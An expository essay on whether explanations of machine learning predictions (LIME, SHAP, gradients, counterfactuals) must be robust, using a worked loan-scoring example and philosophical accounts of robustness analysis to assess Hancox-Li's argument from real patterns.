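# Whether explanations of machine learning predictions must be robust, and what robustness should mean

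## What an explanation of a prediction is, and the ways it can be robust

An explanation of a machine learning prediction is a statement, a list of numbers or a picture that shows why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Lenders, doctors and courts use models whose workings nobody can follow by reading them, and researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods for explaining them. These explanations can change when the input changes slightly, when a lender retrains the model, or when an analyst picks another method, even though the prediction stays the same. Leif Hancox-Li asked in 2020 whether this matters. The answer depends partly on what people want explanations for. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one. The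 answer also depends on which kind of change is at issue, because "robust" can refer to stability under any of them.

### A refused loan and the model behind it

A loan applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has spent two years in her job. A lender's model gives her 32 points, and the lender refuses her because it requires 50.

A trained model is a function, which here takes three numbers and returns a score. To build it, the lender gathers records of past borrowers, chooses a class of functions, such as neural networks or collections of decision trees, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores fit the records with little error. Modellers typically repeat this with other classes and settings, obtain a set of models with similarly low error, and usually deploy the one that does best on data they held back for testing (Freiesleben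 and Grote, 2023, *Beyond generalization*), though the others may be nearly as good.

Many models can fit the same data about equally well but work differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four views of one murder. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best ones.

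Suppose that the lender's model happens to be this, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in the job

For the applicant, that gives 60 − 36 + 8 = 32. This formula is a black box only to the applicant, who sees the refusal but not the formula. It is short enough that anyone who has it can check by hand what an explanation method returns. Real models can be black boxes to the lender too. A neural network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output contains 521 adjustable numbers, and large networks contain millions. Another obstacle, which Schuster and Boge (2025) stress in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, is that a network's parameters have no content of their own, so someone who looks up a single weight learns nothing about income or debt. A lender that understands its model may still keep it secret, to protect the business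 or to stop applicants from gaming it.

An explanation's explanandum is the thing it is meant to explain. For a local explanation, this is a single prediction, such as why this applicant got 32. For a global explanation, it is the whole model, including how the lender's system treats income in general. Schuster and Boge add that the explanandum can also be patterns in the data, for someone who cares more about what the model has learned than about the model itself. They also describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding that pushes people towards local explanations. The most faithful account of a model is a complete description of it, but no human could understand a complete description of a large network, so every usable explanation leaves things out. A local explanation can stay short because it only has to be accurate for one applicant and others very similar to her.

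### Four ways to explain the refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It invents a large number of variations on the case at hand. For an image or a text it removes patches or words; for the applicant it could vary the three numbers, producing someone with £29,000 and slightly more debt, someone with three years in the job, and so on. It asks the black box to score each invented applicant, gives more weight to those who resemble the real one, and fits a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a linear one with few features. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

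L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the black box f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. On the lender's formula, a version that varies the raw numbers and keeps all three features would recover 2, −3 and 4 exactly, because the formula is a flat plane and any sufficiently varied sample reveals it. On a curved model the coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chose and on which applicants the random draw happened to invent.

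SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, the best guess before anyone knows anything about the applicant, and adds her features one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. When features interact, the order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders. For feature i out of n, its share is

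φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. With three features, each has four such subsets, weighted 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the applicant's difference from the average. Say the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and has six years in the job, which gives a score of 74 points. Then income contributes −20, debt −6 and years in the job −16. These add up to −42, the difference between the average score of 74 and this applicant's 32. Averaging over orders affects the result only when features interact. Suppose the model also deducted 12 points from anyone who owes more than £10,000 and has under three years in the job. Starting from the average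 applicant, whichever of these two facts is added second triggers the deduction, so SHAP attributes 6 points of it to each.

To compute v(S), the analyst must decide how to fill in the features that are not known, because the model cannot score an applicant whose debt is blank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. The analyst can use values from a reference group, whatever the applicant's other features are, or only values that fit what is already known about her. In general, the two methods agree only if the features are independent, and income and years in a job rarely are. Two analysts can therefore both run SHAP correctly on the same applicant and model and report different numbers.

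Gradient saliency measures how fast the score would change if one input changed a little, which is the derivative of the score with respect to that input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed this derivative for every pixel of an image and drew the sizes of the derivatives as a map. The idea is not specific to images. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter, Harmeling and colleagues, 2009) had already used the gradient of a classifier's predicted probability as an explanation. For the applicant, the derivatives are the weights, 2, −3 and 4, so years in the job ranks first, whereas SHAP ranked income first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient gives the effect of one more unit and SHAP gives the effect of her distance from the average. The gradient also depends on the unit. Measuring her time in the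 job in months instead of years lowers its derivative from 4 to 1/3 but leaves its SHAP value at −16.

LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency all produce feature attributions, one number per input feature for its contribution to the prediction. A counterfactual explanation has a different form. It states a change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. The applicant is 18 points short, and each extra £1,000 of income brings 2 points, so one counterfactual is: "If your income had been £39,000, you would have received the loan." Owing £6,000 instead of £12,000 would also have done it, as would another four and a half years in the job. To choose among such answers, Wachter and colleagues search for the input x′ that minimises

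λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the score towards the wanted value y′, the second keeps x′ close to the real applicant x, and the search raises λ until the score is near enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results. If the spreads are £12,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and 2.5 years for time in the job, the three changes have distances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.8, so the letter mentions income. If the spread for debt were £10,000 instead, paying off £6,000 would have a distance of only 0.6, and the letter would mention debt. On complicated models, the search can also find different counterfactuals from different random starting points. Wachter and colleagues consider this useful and recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest change is not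 always one that a person can make. A change that the applicant can make to obtain a better decision is called recourse.

### What "robust" means

Freiesleben and Grote noticed that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for many things and often leave it undefined. Their own definition has four parts. A target is robust to a modifier if changes to the modifier within a stated domain move the target by no more than a stated tolerance. In symbols, lightly simplified:

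d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α  for every m in D

T is the target, which is supposed to stay the same, such as the applicant's SHAP values. M is the modifier, which changes, such as her income. D is the domain, the range of changes that count, and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, so the formula compares the target before and after that change. The distance d measures how far the target moved, and the tolerance has no meaning without it.

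"For every" makes the definition strict, since one bad case inside the domain is enough to break robustness, even if it hardly ever occurs. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, which weight cases by their likelihood. The domain therefore has to be limited, and they argue that the user must set both the domain and the tolerance to suit the application. They also argue that robustness is a causal notion because models run on physical machines. Schuster and Boge object that the link between an assumption and a result can be purely deductive, and that it would be odd to say that changing the assumption "causes" the result to change. This dispute makes little difference for explanations, because the inequality tests the same thing if do(M = m) is read as plain substitution.

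Now suppose that the lender announces: "Our explanations are robust." That could be true or false of the very same system. Let the lender also hold a second model that predicts repayment equally well:

score = 1.5 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in the job + 13

It also gives the applicant 32 points. Here are five ways to complete the lender's sentence, each starting from the first formula.

| Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance | Result |
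|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP number for income | Her income | Within £1,000 of £30,000 | 3 points | Robust: moves by at most 2 |
| SHAP number for income | Her income | Within £5,000 of £30,000 | 3 points | Not robust: moves by up to 10 |
| Counterfactual, as an income to reach | Her income | Within £5,000 of £30,000 | None | Robust: stays at £39,000 |
| Counterfactual, as a raise to obtain | Her income | Within £5,000 of £30,000 | £1,000 | Not robust: between £4,000 and £14,000 |
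| Counterfactual, as an income to reach | The model | First or second formula | £1,000 | Not robust: £39,000 becomes £42,000 |

In the middle rows, "reach £39,000" and "earn £9,000 more" are the same advice to the same person, yet only one of them stays the same. The choice of distance between explanations matters just as much. Under the second formula, her SHAP numbers are −15, −6 and −20 instead of −20, −6 and −16. No number has moved by more than 5 points, so the explanation passes if the tolerance is 5 points per number. But the main reason for the refusal has switched from income to years in the job, so the explanation fails if the distance counts only whether the main reason stays the same.

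So a bare claim of robustness says nothing until someone names the target, the modifier, the domain and the tolerance.

### Four kinds of explanation robustness

If the target is a model's predictions or accuracy, the definition describes model robustness, which is a separate property. Explanation robustness has an explanation as its target, and its four kinds differ in their modifier.

Input stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations from the same method and model. If the applicant had earned £30,200, she should have received much the same reasons for her refusal. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that this matters in practice because people assume an explanation for one case carries over to similar cases, and they may act wrongly if it does not. They also point out that the issue arises only for local explanations, since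 a global explanation does not vary with the input.

Model agreement means that different models that predict about equally well yield the same explanation. The applicant's explanation lacks it, because SHAP attributes her unfavorable prediction to her income under the lender's first formula and to her short time in the job under the second. The Rashomon effect makes such disagreement possible.

Method agreement means that different explanation methods yield the same explanation of the same model or prediction. The applicant's explanations lack this too, since SHAP ranks income first and the gradient ranks years in the job first. How bad that is depends on whether the two methods measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that many disagreements come from different choices about what to compare the input with or which neighbourhood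 to sample. Such disagreement need not mean that either method is wrong. Schuster and Boge make method agreement a criterion of trustworthy explanation, but they concede that all the methods might agree and still be wrong, so they first require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases.

Repeatability means that the same method, run again on the same model and input, yields the same explanation. If the lender ran LIME twice on the applicant's file, both runs should give her the same reasons. The gradient of a fixed formula is always repeatable because nothing in the calculation is random. LIME draws random samples, but Ribeiro and colleagues called it "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the way it weights them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) instead treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A new random seed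 clearly tests repeatability, but some settings are borderline. A new reference group for SHAP, for example, changes the question being answered, so it is closer to a change of method.

None of these four kinds of robustness guarantees another. An exact SHAP calculation on the lender's short formula gives the same result every time, but the applicant's main reason still changes under the second formula. Even all four together don't guarantee faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports the way the model produces its output. A program that printed "income" for every applicant and every model would be robust in all four ways, whether or not the model used income.

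Published terminology does not match these distinctions. Subhash and colleagues use "robustness" for input stability alone. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, use it for changes to the input, the model and the explainer's settings, after finding that "sensitivity", "robustness" and "stability" were used for overlapping ideas. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) reserves "robustness" for cases where the model is fixed and "stability" for cases where it changes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses "stability" to mean similar explanations for similar instances, which would be "robustness" under that rule. Schuster and Boge call method agreement "explanatory robustness". Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 362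 publications on evaluating explanations in *Unifying VXAI*, chose "continuity" for input stability to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. Two papers can therefore both report that an explanation method is stable even though one research team changed the applicant's income and the other retrained the lender's model.

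## Hancox-Li's argument from real patterns

People who disagree about whether explanations should be robust may want them to explain different things. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, starts from this possibility. He worked at the bank Capital One when he published the paper, which lists four explananda. For the lender's model they would be:

1. How the model turns inputs into outputs close to one particular input, such as this applicant's file. LIME produces explanations of this kind.
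2. How the model turns inputs into outputs in general. The lender's formula is a complete answer.
3. Why this input led to this outcome, and how to change the input to get another outcome. Counterfactual explanations cover this and leave out the model's mechanism.
4. How the model captures real patterns in the data, for instance whether people who have spent longer in a job really do repay more often.

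Someone who had the formula and knew nothing about borrowers could give the first three explanations, but the fourth depends on facts about the world. Hancox-Li borrows the phrase "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for large-scale regularities, which he thinks most machine learning applications are likely to find. These patterns need not reflect direct causation. If several accurate models all contain the same interaction between two variables, one variable may affect the other, the two may have a common cause, or they may stand in for other things that are causally connected.

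Hancox-Li argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that we want to find real patterns in the world. The computer scientists David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola had briefly suggested something similar, and he supplies the argument for it. He fears that we lose objectivity when several explanations are equally good in other respects and someone presents one of them as the correct one. The lender does this if it tells the applicant that her income was the main problem without mentioning its equally accurate second formula, in which the main problem was her short time in the job.

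### Several routes to one explanation

Hancox-Li adapts his definition of robustness from the philosophy of economics. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) observe that economic models rest on idealisations and that it is usually difficult to tell which of these are harmful. Economists therefore derive the same result from different assumptions. A theorem is "derivationally robust" if they can derive it in several ways that are at least partly independent. Similarly, Hancox-Li calls an explanation robust if one can reach it in several ways that are at least partly independent.

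Hancox-Li is inconsistent about what counts as a route. In his definition, the routes are different explanation methods, so robustness means method agreement. In his summary, he asks that different models with similar predictions lead to the same explanation, which is model agreement. Model agreement suits his purpose better. SHAP and the gradient disagreed about the applicant only because they measure different things, so their disagreement is not evidence about borrowers. But if the same SHAP calculation gives different answers for two accurate models, the difference raises a question about borrowers.

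Hancox-Li collects three reasons from philosophers of science for treating agreement between different routes to a result as a sign that the result is real. First, a result that follows from several different assumptions does not depend on the differences between them. A neural network and a collection of decision trees treat the relation between income and repayment differently, so a finding that appears in both does not depend on the peculiarities of either. Second, agreement protects against errors in the data. If slightly different input values give the same result, a measurement error of that size would not have changed it. Third, a result reached by several independent routes is less likely to be unreliable, because all the routes would have to fail, whereas a single method fails if any of its steps fails.

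The idea is usually traced to the biologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he estimated that a faithful model of evolving populations might need 100 simultaneous equations and many parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Biologists have to simplify, but then they cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. One model of how species adapt to uncertain environments had only two types of habitat, another had a continuous range, and a third added a simple genetic system. All three led to the conclusion that uncertainty favours species able to live in a broad range of conditions. Levins called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection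 of independent lies".

The arithmetic behind Hancox-Li's third reason comes from Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). Wimsatt borrowed it from the engineering theory of reliability. If a derivation has m steps and each independently goes wrong with probability p₀, the derivation succeeds with probability (1 − p₀)ᵐ. Five steps with a 5% risk each give a 23% risk of failure. But if there are m independent derivations, each failing with probability p₀, and one sound derivation is enough, they all fail with probability p₀ᵐ. Two derivations with a 23% risk each would both fail only about 5% of the time.

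Hancox-Li says that the errors of the steps add up, which is a good approximation when they are small (it gives 25% here). He also says that a method is only as reliable as its weakest link, but Wimsatt had already pointed out that a chain is less reliable than that. In the example, each link has a 5% risk of error and the chain has a 23% risk.

### What happens when errors are correlated

Consider two methods that each identify the wrong main reason 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

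p² + ρp(1 − p)

The second term is the covariance of two errors that each occur with probability p. With ρ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% for independent errors. With ρ = 1 it gives 20%, so the second method is useless as a check.

Once two methods have agreed, the relevant number is the chance that their shared answer is wrong. If the question is whether income was the main reason, yes or no, two wrong methods always agree. Independent methods are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their shared answer is wrong in 4 out of 68 cases, or 6%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, so their shared answer is wrong in 12 out of 84 cases, or 14%. In that case, agreement from a second method reduces the risk of error only modestly, from 20% with a single method to 14%.

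More methods may not help. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 arises because, on half of all questions, something the methods share determines all their answers, and on the other half they err independently. Ten fully independent methods would all be wrong in about one in ten million cases. Ten of these methods, or even a thousand, would all be wrong in 10% of cases, because on half the questions they amount to a single method with a 20% error rate.

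Models in a Rashomon set all learn from the same data, so their explanations can share errors. If the lender's records list the years since each borrower's last promotion under the heading "years in job", neural networks and decision trees will both learn from the faulty column, and they may agree that time in the job hardly matters. The lender also never found out whether the people it refused in the past would have repaid, so none of its models can learn from them. How strongly such flaws correlate the errors of explanations in practice is an empirical question, and Hancox-Li offers no figure. In a footnote, he leaves it to future work to say in what sense the models in a Rashomon set are independent.

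Some philosophers doubt that agreement between theoretical models is evidence of anything, because whatever the models imply comes from their assumptions. Hancox-Li answers in another footnote that this worry is smaller for machine learning, where people build models on empirical data. He is right, but the models share the data that connect them to the world. Those data are therefore a likely source of common errors, which makes his argument harder to defend.

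Lehtinen (2018), in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, explains the philosopher James Woodward's distinction between derivational robustness, which concerns results from theoretical models, and inferential robustness, which concerns conclusions that people draw from a set of data. Hancox-Li borrowed the term "derivational robustness", but agreement within a Rashomon set looks much more like inferential robustness, because the analyst varies the analysis and keeps the data the same. If all the good models rank income first, she can be fairly sure that this isn't a quirk of one model, but she has learned nothing about whether the records are right.

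Biologists have been misled by common errors of this kind. Levins himself gave a small example, the claim that species with a high rate of increase have smaller populations on average. It follows from the standard equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. Another biologist had derived it from a quite different system of predators and prey. Levins saw that both derivations worked for the same reason. In both models a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had intended and which may be false of real animals. If one subtracts a further term px for losses to outside predators, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which goes up with r, and the claim can turn into its opposite.

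Wimsatt describes a more serious case. For years, most leading theorists of evolution doubted that natural selection between groups has much effect, and twelve mathematical models seemed to support them. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection working in the opposite direction, across a wide range of conditions. When he went back to the models, he found five simplifying assumptions. Each model made at least three of them, and five models made them all. All five assumptions were unrealistic, and each alone made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. The modellers included people sympathetic to group selection, so bias in favour of the conclusion doesn't explain why their assumptions overlapped. Wimsatt blames shared habits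 of simplification, and calls the robustness of the models' conclusion illusory.

### Whether agreement between models is evidence at all

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober challenged the basis of Levins's method. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they objected that robustness analysis is a nonempirical form of confirmation and works only in unusual circumstances. When a second model of a population yields the same result as the first, nobody has observed anything new about the population. Agreement would establish the result if, for example, we knew that at least one of the models was true, because anything they all imply would then be true as well, but modellers seldom know this. The objection also applies to the lender, who observes no additional borrowers by training a second model.

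Weisberg replied that robust theorems can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence for them. Kuorikoski and colleagues have a more specific defence, already set out in *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007). An economic model combines core assumptions about the economy with others made to keep the mathematics manageable. If the result survives when the economist replaces one of these convenient assumptions, that assumption's falsity is no longer a reason to reject the result. Kuorikoski and colleagues later explained, in answer to critics, that this supports the link between the core assumptions and the result but doesn't establish whether the core assumptions are true. Lehtinen, one of those colleagues, accepts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that robustness by itself doesn't generate empirical confirmation, which also requires some connection between the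 models' results and evidence.

Their defence works for machine learning too, within the same limits. The records and the choice of features correspond to the core, and the type of model corresponds to the convenient assumption. The lender tests the statement "if our records are sound, income matters most" by replacing a neural network with decision trees. It can become quite confident that this statement is true even if it remains doubtful that the records are sound.

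Even this defence needs a kind of independence. Kuorikoski and colleagues require that, before anyone does the derivations, knowing whether the result follows from one set of assumptions gives no information about whether it follows from another. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, there is no benefit if the two sets share some false content and the result depends on it. The defence is still disputed. Critics replied that models are rarely independent in this way, and Harris (2021) went further in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, arguing that the required independence is unfeasible.

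Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, gives up on independence and asks what a new result rules out. His example is the jittering of pollen grains in water, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in 1827. Random collisions with water molecules would explain it, but so would a sexual drive in the pollen. More pollen would not help to decide. A speck of inorganic material does, because if molecules are responsible it should jitter too, and if the drive is responsible it should stay still. Formally, let E be the earlier observations, H the hypothesis, H′ a competing one that also explains E, and R the new observation. If H makes R nearly certain and H′ makes its absence nearly certain, then observing R raises the probability of H:

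Pr(H | E and R) > Pr(H | E)

On this account, the lender should choose its second route by asking which rival explanation it could eliminate. If the lender suspects that income ranks first because of how neural networks work, training decision trees on the same records is a good test. This wouldn't test whether the records themselves are wrong, which the lender would need other records to check.

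Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments on pollen but denies that it extends to many cases in which only models agree. The pollen's jittering and the collisions that would explain it both happen in the world, but when several epidemiological models show that a measure would eradicate a disease, the eradication happens in "model land". The measure's real effectiveness can't by itself explain what the models show, just as a person's weight can't explain the reading on a scale unless the scale works. So the hypothesis has to be both that the measure works and that the models are adequate, by more than luck, for finding out whether it works.

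Harris then considers models with incompatible assumptions, and compares them to people a detective questions about a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it. If two people name the same suspect, the detective cannot explain this by supposing that both are witnesses, so Schupbach's account has no hypothesis to confirm. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all promised to give the same answer, so questioning a second person eliminates no rival. Modellers are like the detective in Room A if they believe that at most one of their models can be adequate, and like the detective in Room B if they believe that the differences between the models don't affect the result. Harris argues that the account fails in both rooms, so the detective can know that it fails without knowing which room she is in.

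This last step seems hasty. A detective who thinks she could be in either room gives some probability to being in Room B, where the two people are witnesses. A second matching answer should raise that probability, because in Room A the second person might well have named someone else. Schupbach's reasoning may therefore still hold for people who are unsure how their models relate, a position Harris herself thinks is very common.

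She allows that agreement can still have some value. As more people in Room A name the same suspect without colluding, it becomes more likely that the one real witness is among them, so the detective can be more confident without explaining why they agree. Someone could similarly argue that agreement among more models counts for more because at least one of them is more likely to be adequate. Harris adds that this argument requires some idea of what an adequate model would look like and how well the collection covers the possibilities. A Rashomon set can contain a huge number of models and still cover the possibilities badly. For example, if borrowers mostly repay because their relatives help them, and the lender has no data on relatives, no model in the set is adequate.

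### Where he requires robustness

The need for robustness is clearest in science. Hancox-Li mentions doctors who could combine patterns from an interpretable model with their own causal knowledge to find hypotheses worth testing. A pattern that appears in only one of several hundred equally good models is a poor candidate for an expensive study.

He also argues that people who care only about prediction need robust explanations if they want to improve the next version of their model. Suppose the lender is deciding whether to collect more detailed data on income or on employment history. Its first formula suggests income and its second suggests employment. If it looks at only one formula, it may spend money on the wrong data. Explanations that reflect real patterns can also help it decide how to process and combine features, and judge whether the outputs make sense. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola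 had suggested that non-robust explanations are good enough for debugging a model. Hancox-Li replies that this depends on what debugging includes, because such explanations are good enough for checking that the model's outputs match our understanding of its mathematics but are a poor guide to making it more accurate.

He doesn't require robustness for that kind of checking, or for telling people how the model in use processed their data. If the lender used the first formula, then "income lowered your score by 20 points" is a correct report whatever the second formula would have given. He does require it where accountability includes showing that the model rests on an understanding of the real world. He also argues, on ethical grounds, that a correct report can mislead people who take it as a justification, and that freedom to choose among models is a moral hazard.

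The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin welcomes the multiplicity of good models that worries Hancox-Li. As he presents her view, it lets an expert impose further requirements without losing accuracy. A loan officer might require that longer employment never lower a score. If thousands of models predict about equally well, some of them probably meet this requirement. The lender can then pick one that is also simple enough to read, so that the explanation comes directly from the model that makes the decisions.

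Hancox-Li agrees that this is an advantage if such an expert exists and bases her requirements on reality rather than the organisation's convenience. But he doubts that her requirements would settle which model to choose. Where many inputs are causally entangled, several models that rank the features quite differently will probably meet every requirement she can defend. He would rather summarise the whole set of good models, for instance by giving the range of importance each feature has across them.

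Much of the disagreement disappears once the things being explained are separated. Rudin's procedure gives a faithful account of one well-chosen model, which is the second item on Hancox-Li's list, but it does not give the fourth. A lender can use one readable model for its decisions and still consult the whole set of models before drawing conclusions about borrowers.

A further objection is that this argument comes from the study of scientific models, which usually aim to identify causes, whereas many machine learning models only predict. Hancox-Li responds by pointing to model improvement and by questioning the contrast. Decision trees work well for many phenomena that aren't produced by anything like a decision tree. They can still reveal which features interact strongly, and researchers can then investigate those interactions by other means. Physicists similarly use "phenomenological"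 models as hints towards more fundamental ones. Hancox-Li adds that some philosophers accept non-causal explanations in science, such as those that appeal to constraints on a system.

This is a fair answer, but it makes "real pattern" a weaker notion than readers may assume. Every good model of loan repayment might rank postcode as the most important feature because postcodes correlate with family wealth. That pattern would be real, but moving house would not make an applicant more likely to repay.

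### From agreement to input stability

Hancox-Li defines robustness as agreement between routes, but his first example of its absence is a failure of input stability. In that example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed inputs slightly and often got drastically different explanations from LIME and SHAP. Each comparison kept the method and the model fixed and changed only the input. The altered input is strictly speaking a different case with its own explanation, so a difference between the two explanations is not a disagreement between routes.

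He gives three reasons for being troubled by the result, and two of them could close the gap. The first is that all measurement has finite precision. If the applicant's payslips show an income of £30,000 but the true figure could be £300 higher or lower, every value in that range is a candidate description of the same woman. The explanations for those values are therefore competing explanations of one refusal, which closes the gap within the range of measurement error. The lender's formula easily passes a robustness test over that range, because a £300 difference changes her SHAP number for income by only 0.6 points.

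But measurement error gives a reason to expect the same explanation only when the change in income is small. It gives no such reason for an applicant who earns £35,000, who is a different person. The routes are also far from independent, because they share the method, the model and all the training data. And the test covers only errors in this applicant's file. Changing her income by £300 will not reveal whether the lender recorded thousands of past borrowers' incomes wrongly. Hancox-Li's second general reason for robustness, protection against errors in the data, is therefore narrower than it sounds.

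His other linking premise is that similar phenomena normally have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems. This premise covers more than measurement error and, as his thesis requires, is about the world. But it can fail even without chaos. One version of the lender's model, described earlier, deducts 12 points from anyone who owes more than £10,000 and has under three years in the job. If two people each earn £30,000 and have two years in the job, but one owes £9,900 and the other £10,100, they score 38.3 and 25.7, and the lender refuses both. The deduction belongs only in the second person's explanation, so a method that gave both people the same reasons would be wrong about one of them. Taxes, benefits and legal rules have thresholds like this, so the jump could also be a real pattern. An unstable explanation is therefore suspicious only where there is independent reason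 to expect smoothness.

The remaining reason is about the model. We normally expect a black box to treat neighbouring inputs similarly, especially when they get the same output, so an explanation that changes sharply between such inputs may not capture how the black box works. Hancox-Li adds that we cannot check against the black box which of two local explanations describes it better. This reason does not depend on an interest in real patterns, because a regulator who wanted only a correct account of the lender's model would have the same concern. So if the reason is good, input stability can matter to people who have no interest in the fourth explanandum, and his thesis ties robustness too closely to real patterns.

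### What is left to measurement

Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models predict equally well but one ranks income first and the other ranks years in the job first, nobody should take either ranking, on its own, as a fact about borrowers. This holds whether or not the models are independent, even if both learned from the same flawed records. Hancox-Li's argument is strongest here, because it shows that someone who wants to know about the world needs more than an accurate model with a faithful explanation.

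Inferring that a pattern is real because models agree on it requires numbers that a philosophical argument can't supply. One is the correlation between the models' errors. If two models each have a 20% error rate, the chance that both are wrong is 4% if their errors are independent, but 12% if the correlation is 0.5. Researchers could estimate the correlation by simulating borrowers whose behaviour they specify, training many models on the simulated data, and counting how often the explanations are wrong together. Training models on another lender's records would give some idea of how much of the agreement comes from the way the first lender keeps its records. Researchers would also have to measure how often equally accurate models disagree, and how much a small change in the input changes an explanation.

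## How a model's robustness differs from its explanation's

Hancox-Li expects a black box to treat neighbouring inputs similarly, so he is suspicious of an explanation that changes sharply between them. Computer scientists often reason the same way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) that when a slight change to the input barely affects the prediction, we would hope that it barely affects the explanation too. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test that Wiegreffe and colleagues based on a similar idea. They add random noise to the inputs of a model that outputs both a label and a written explanation, and check whether the labels and the explanations become unstable at the same noise levels. They consider this match necessary for an explanation to be faithful.

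A model's robustness and its explanation's robustness need not go together, though both ideas assume they do. Four examples, all small enough to check by hand, show this.

### A stable explanation of an unstable prediction

Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, a and b, calculates the score 2a − b, and outputs "yes" if the score is above 0 and "no" otherwise. At a = 1 and b = 1.99, the score is 0.01 and the label is "yes". If b rises to 2.01, the score falls to −0.01 and the label becomes "no". The gradient of the score, which serves as the explanation, is (2, −1) everywhere. A change of 0.02 in one input therefore reverses the prediction but leaves the explanation unchanged. The explanation is also correct, since one more unit of a adds 2 to the score on either side of the boundary.

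This correct explanation would fail Wiegreffe's test. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs at the first point flips the label about 48% of the time but never changes the gradient. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues designed the test for written explanations of a label, and a sentence that begins "the answer is yes because" ought to change when the answer becomes no. The gradient explains the score, which changed by only 0.02. A counterfactual explanation is about the label, and it does change. At the first point, b has to rise by 0.01 to get the other label, and at the second it has to fall by slightly more than 0.01.

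### An unstable explanation of a stable prediction

The opposite happens with the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

which is a straight line with a tiny, rapid ripple. When x goes from 0 to π/1000, or about 0.003, the output also rises by about 0.003, and it never exceeds 0.012 on the way. The gradient is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

and it goes from 11 to −9. At the first point, the explanation is that a higher x raises the output, and at the second that a higher x lowers it. The ripple is only 0.01 high, but it repeats so quickly that it adds or subtracts up to 0.01 × 1000 = 10 from the slope.

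Researchers often measure an explanation's instability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The largest such ratio is called the Lipschitz constant. Between these two points, the ratio is about 6,400 for the explanation and exactly 1 for the prediction.

Even so, both explanations are correct. From x = 0, a step of 0.0001 raises the output by 0.0011, which is 11 times the step. From x = π/1000, the same step lowers it by 0.0009. Anyone who can query the model precisely enough can confirm this without knowing the formula. So if two local explanations describe slopes, we can check against the black box which one describes it better, and Hancox-Li was too pessimistic when he wrote that we cannot.

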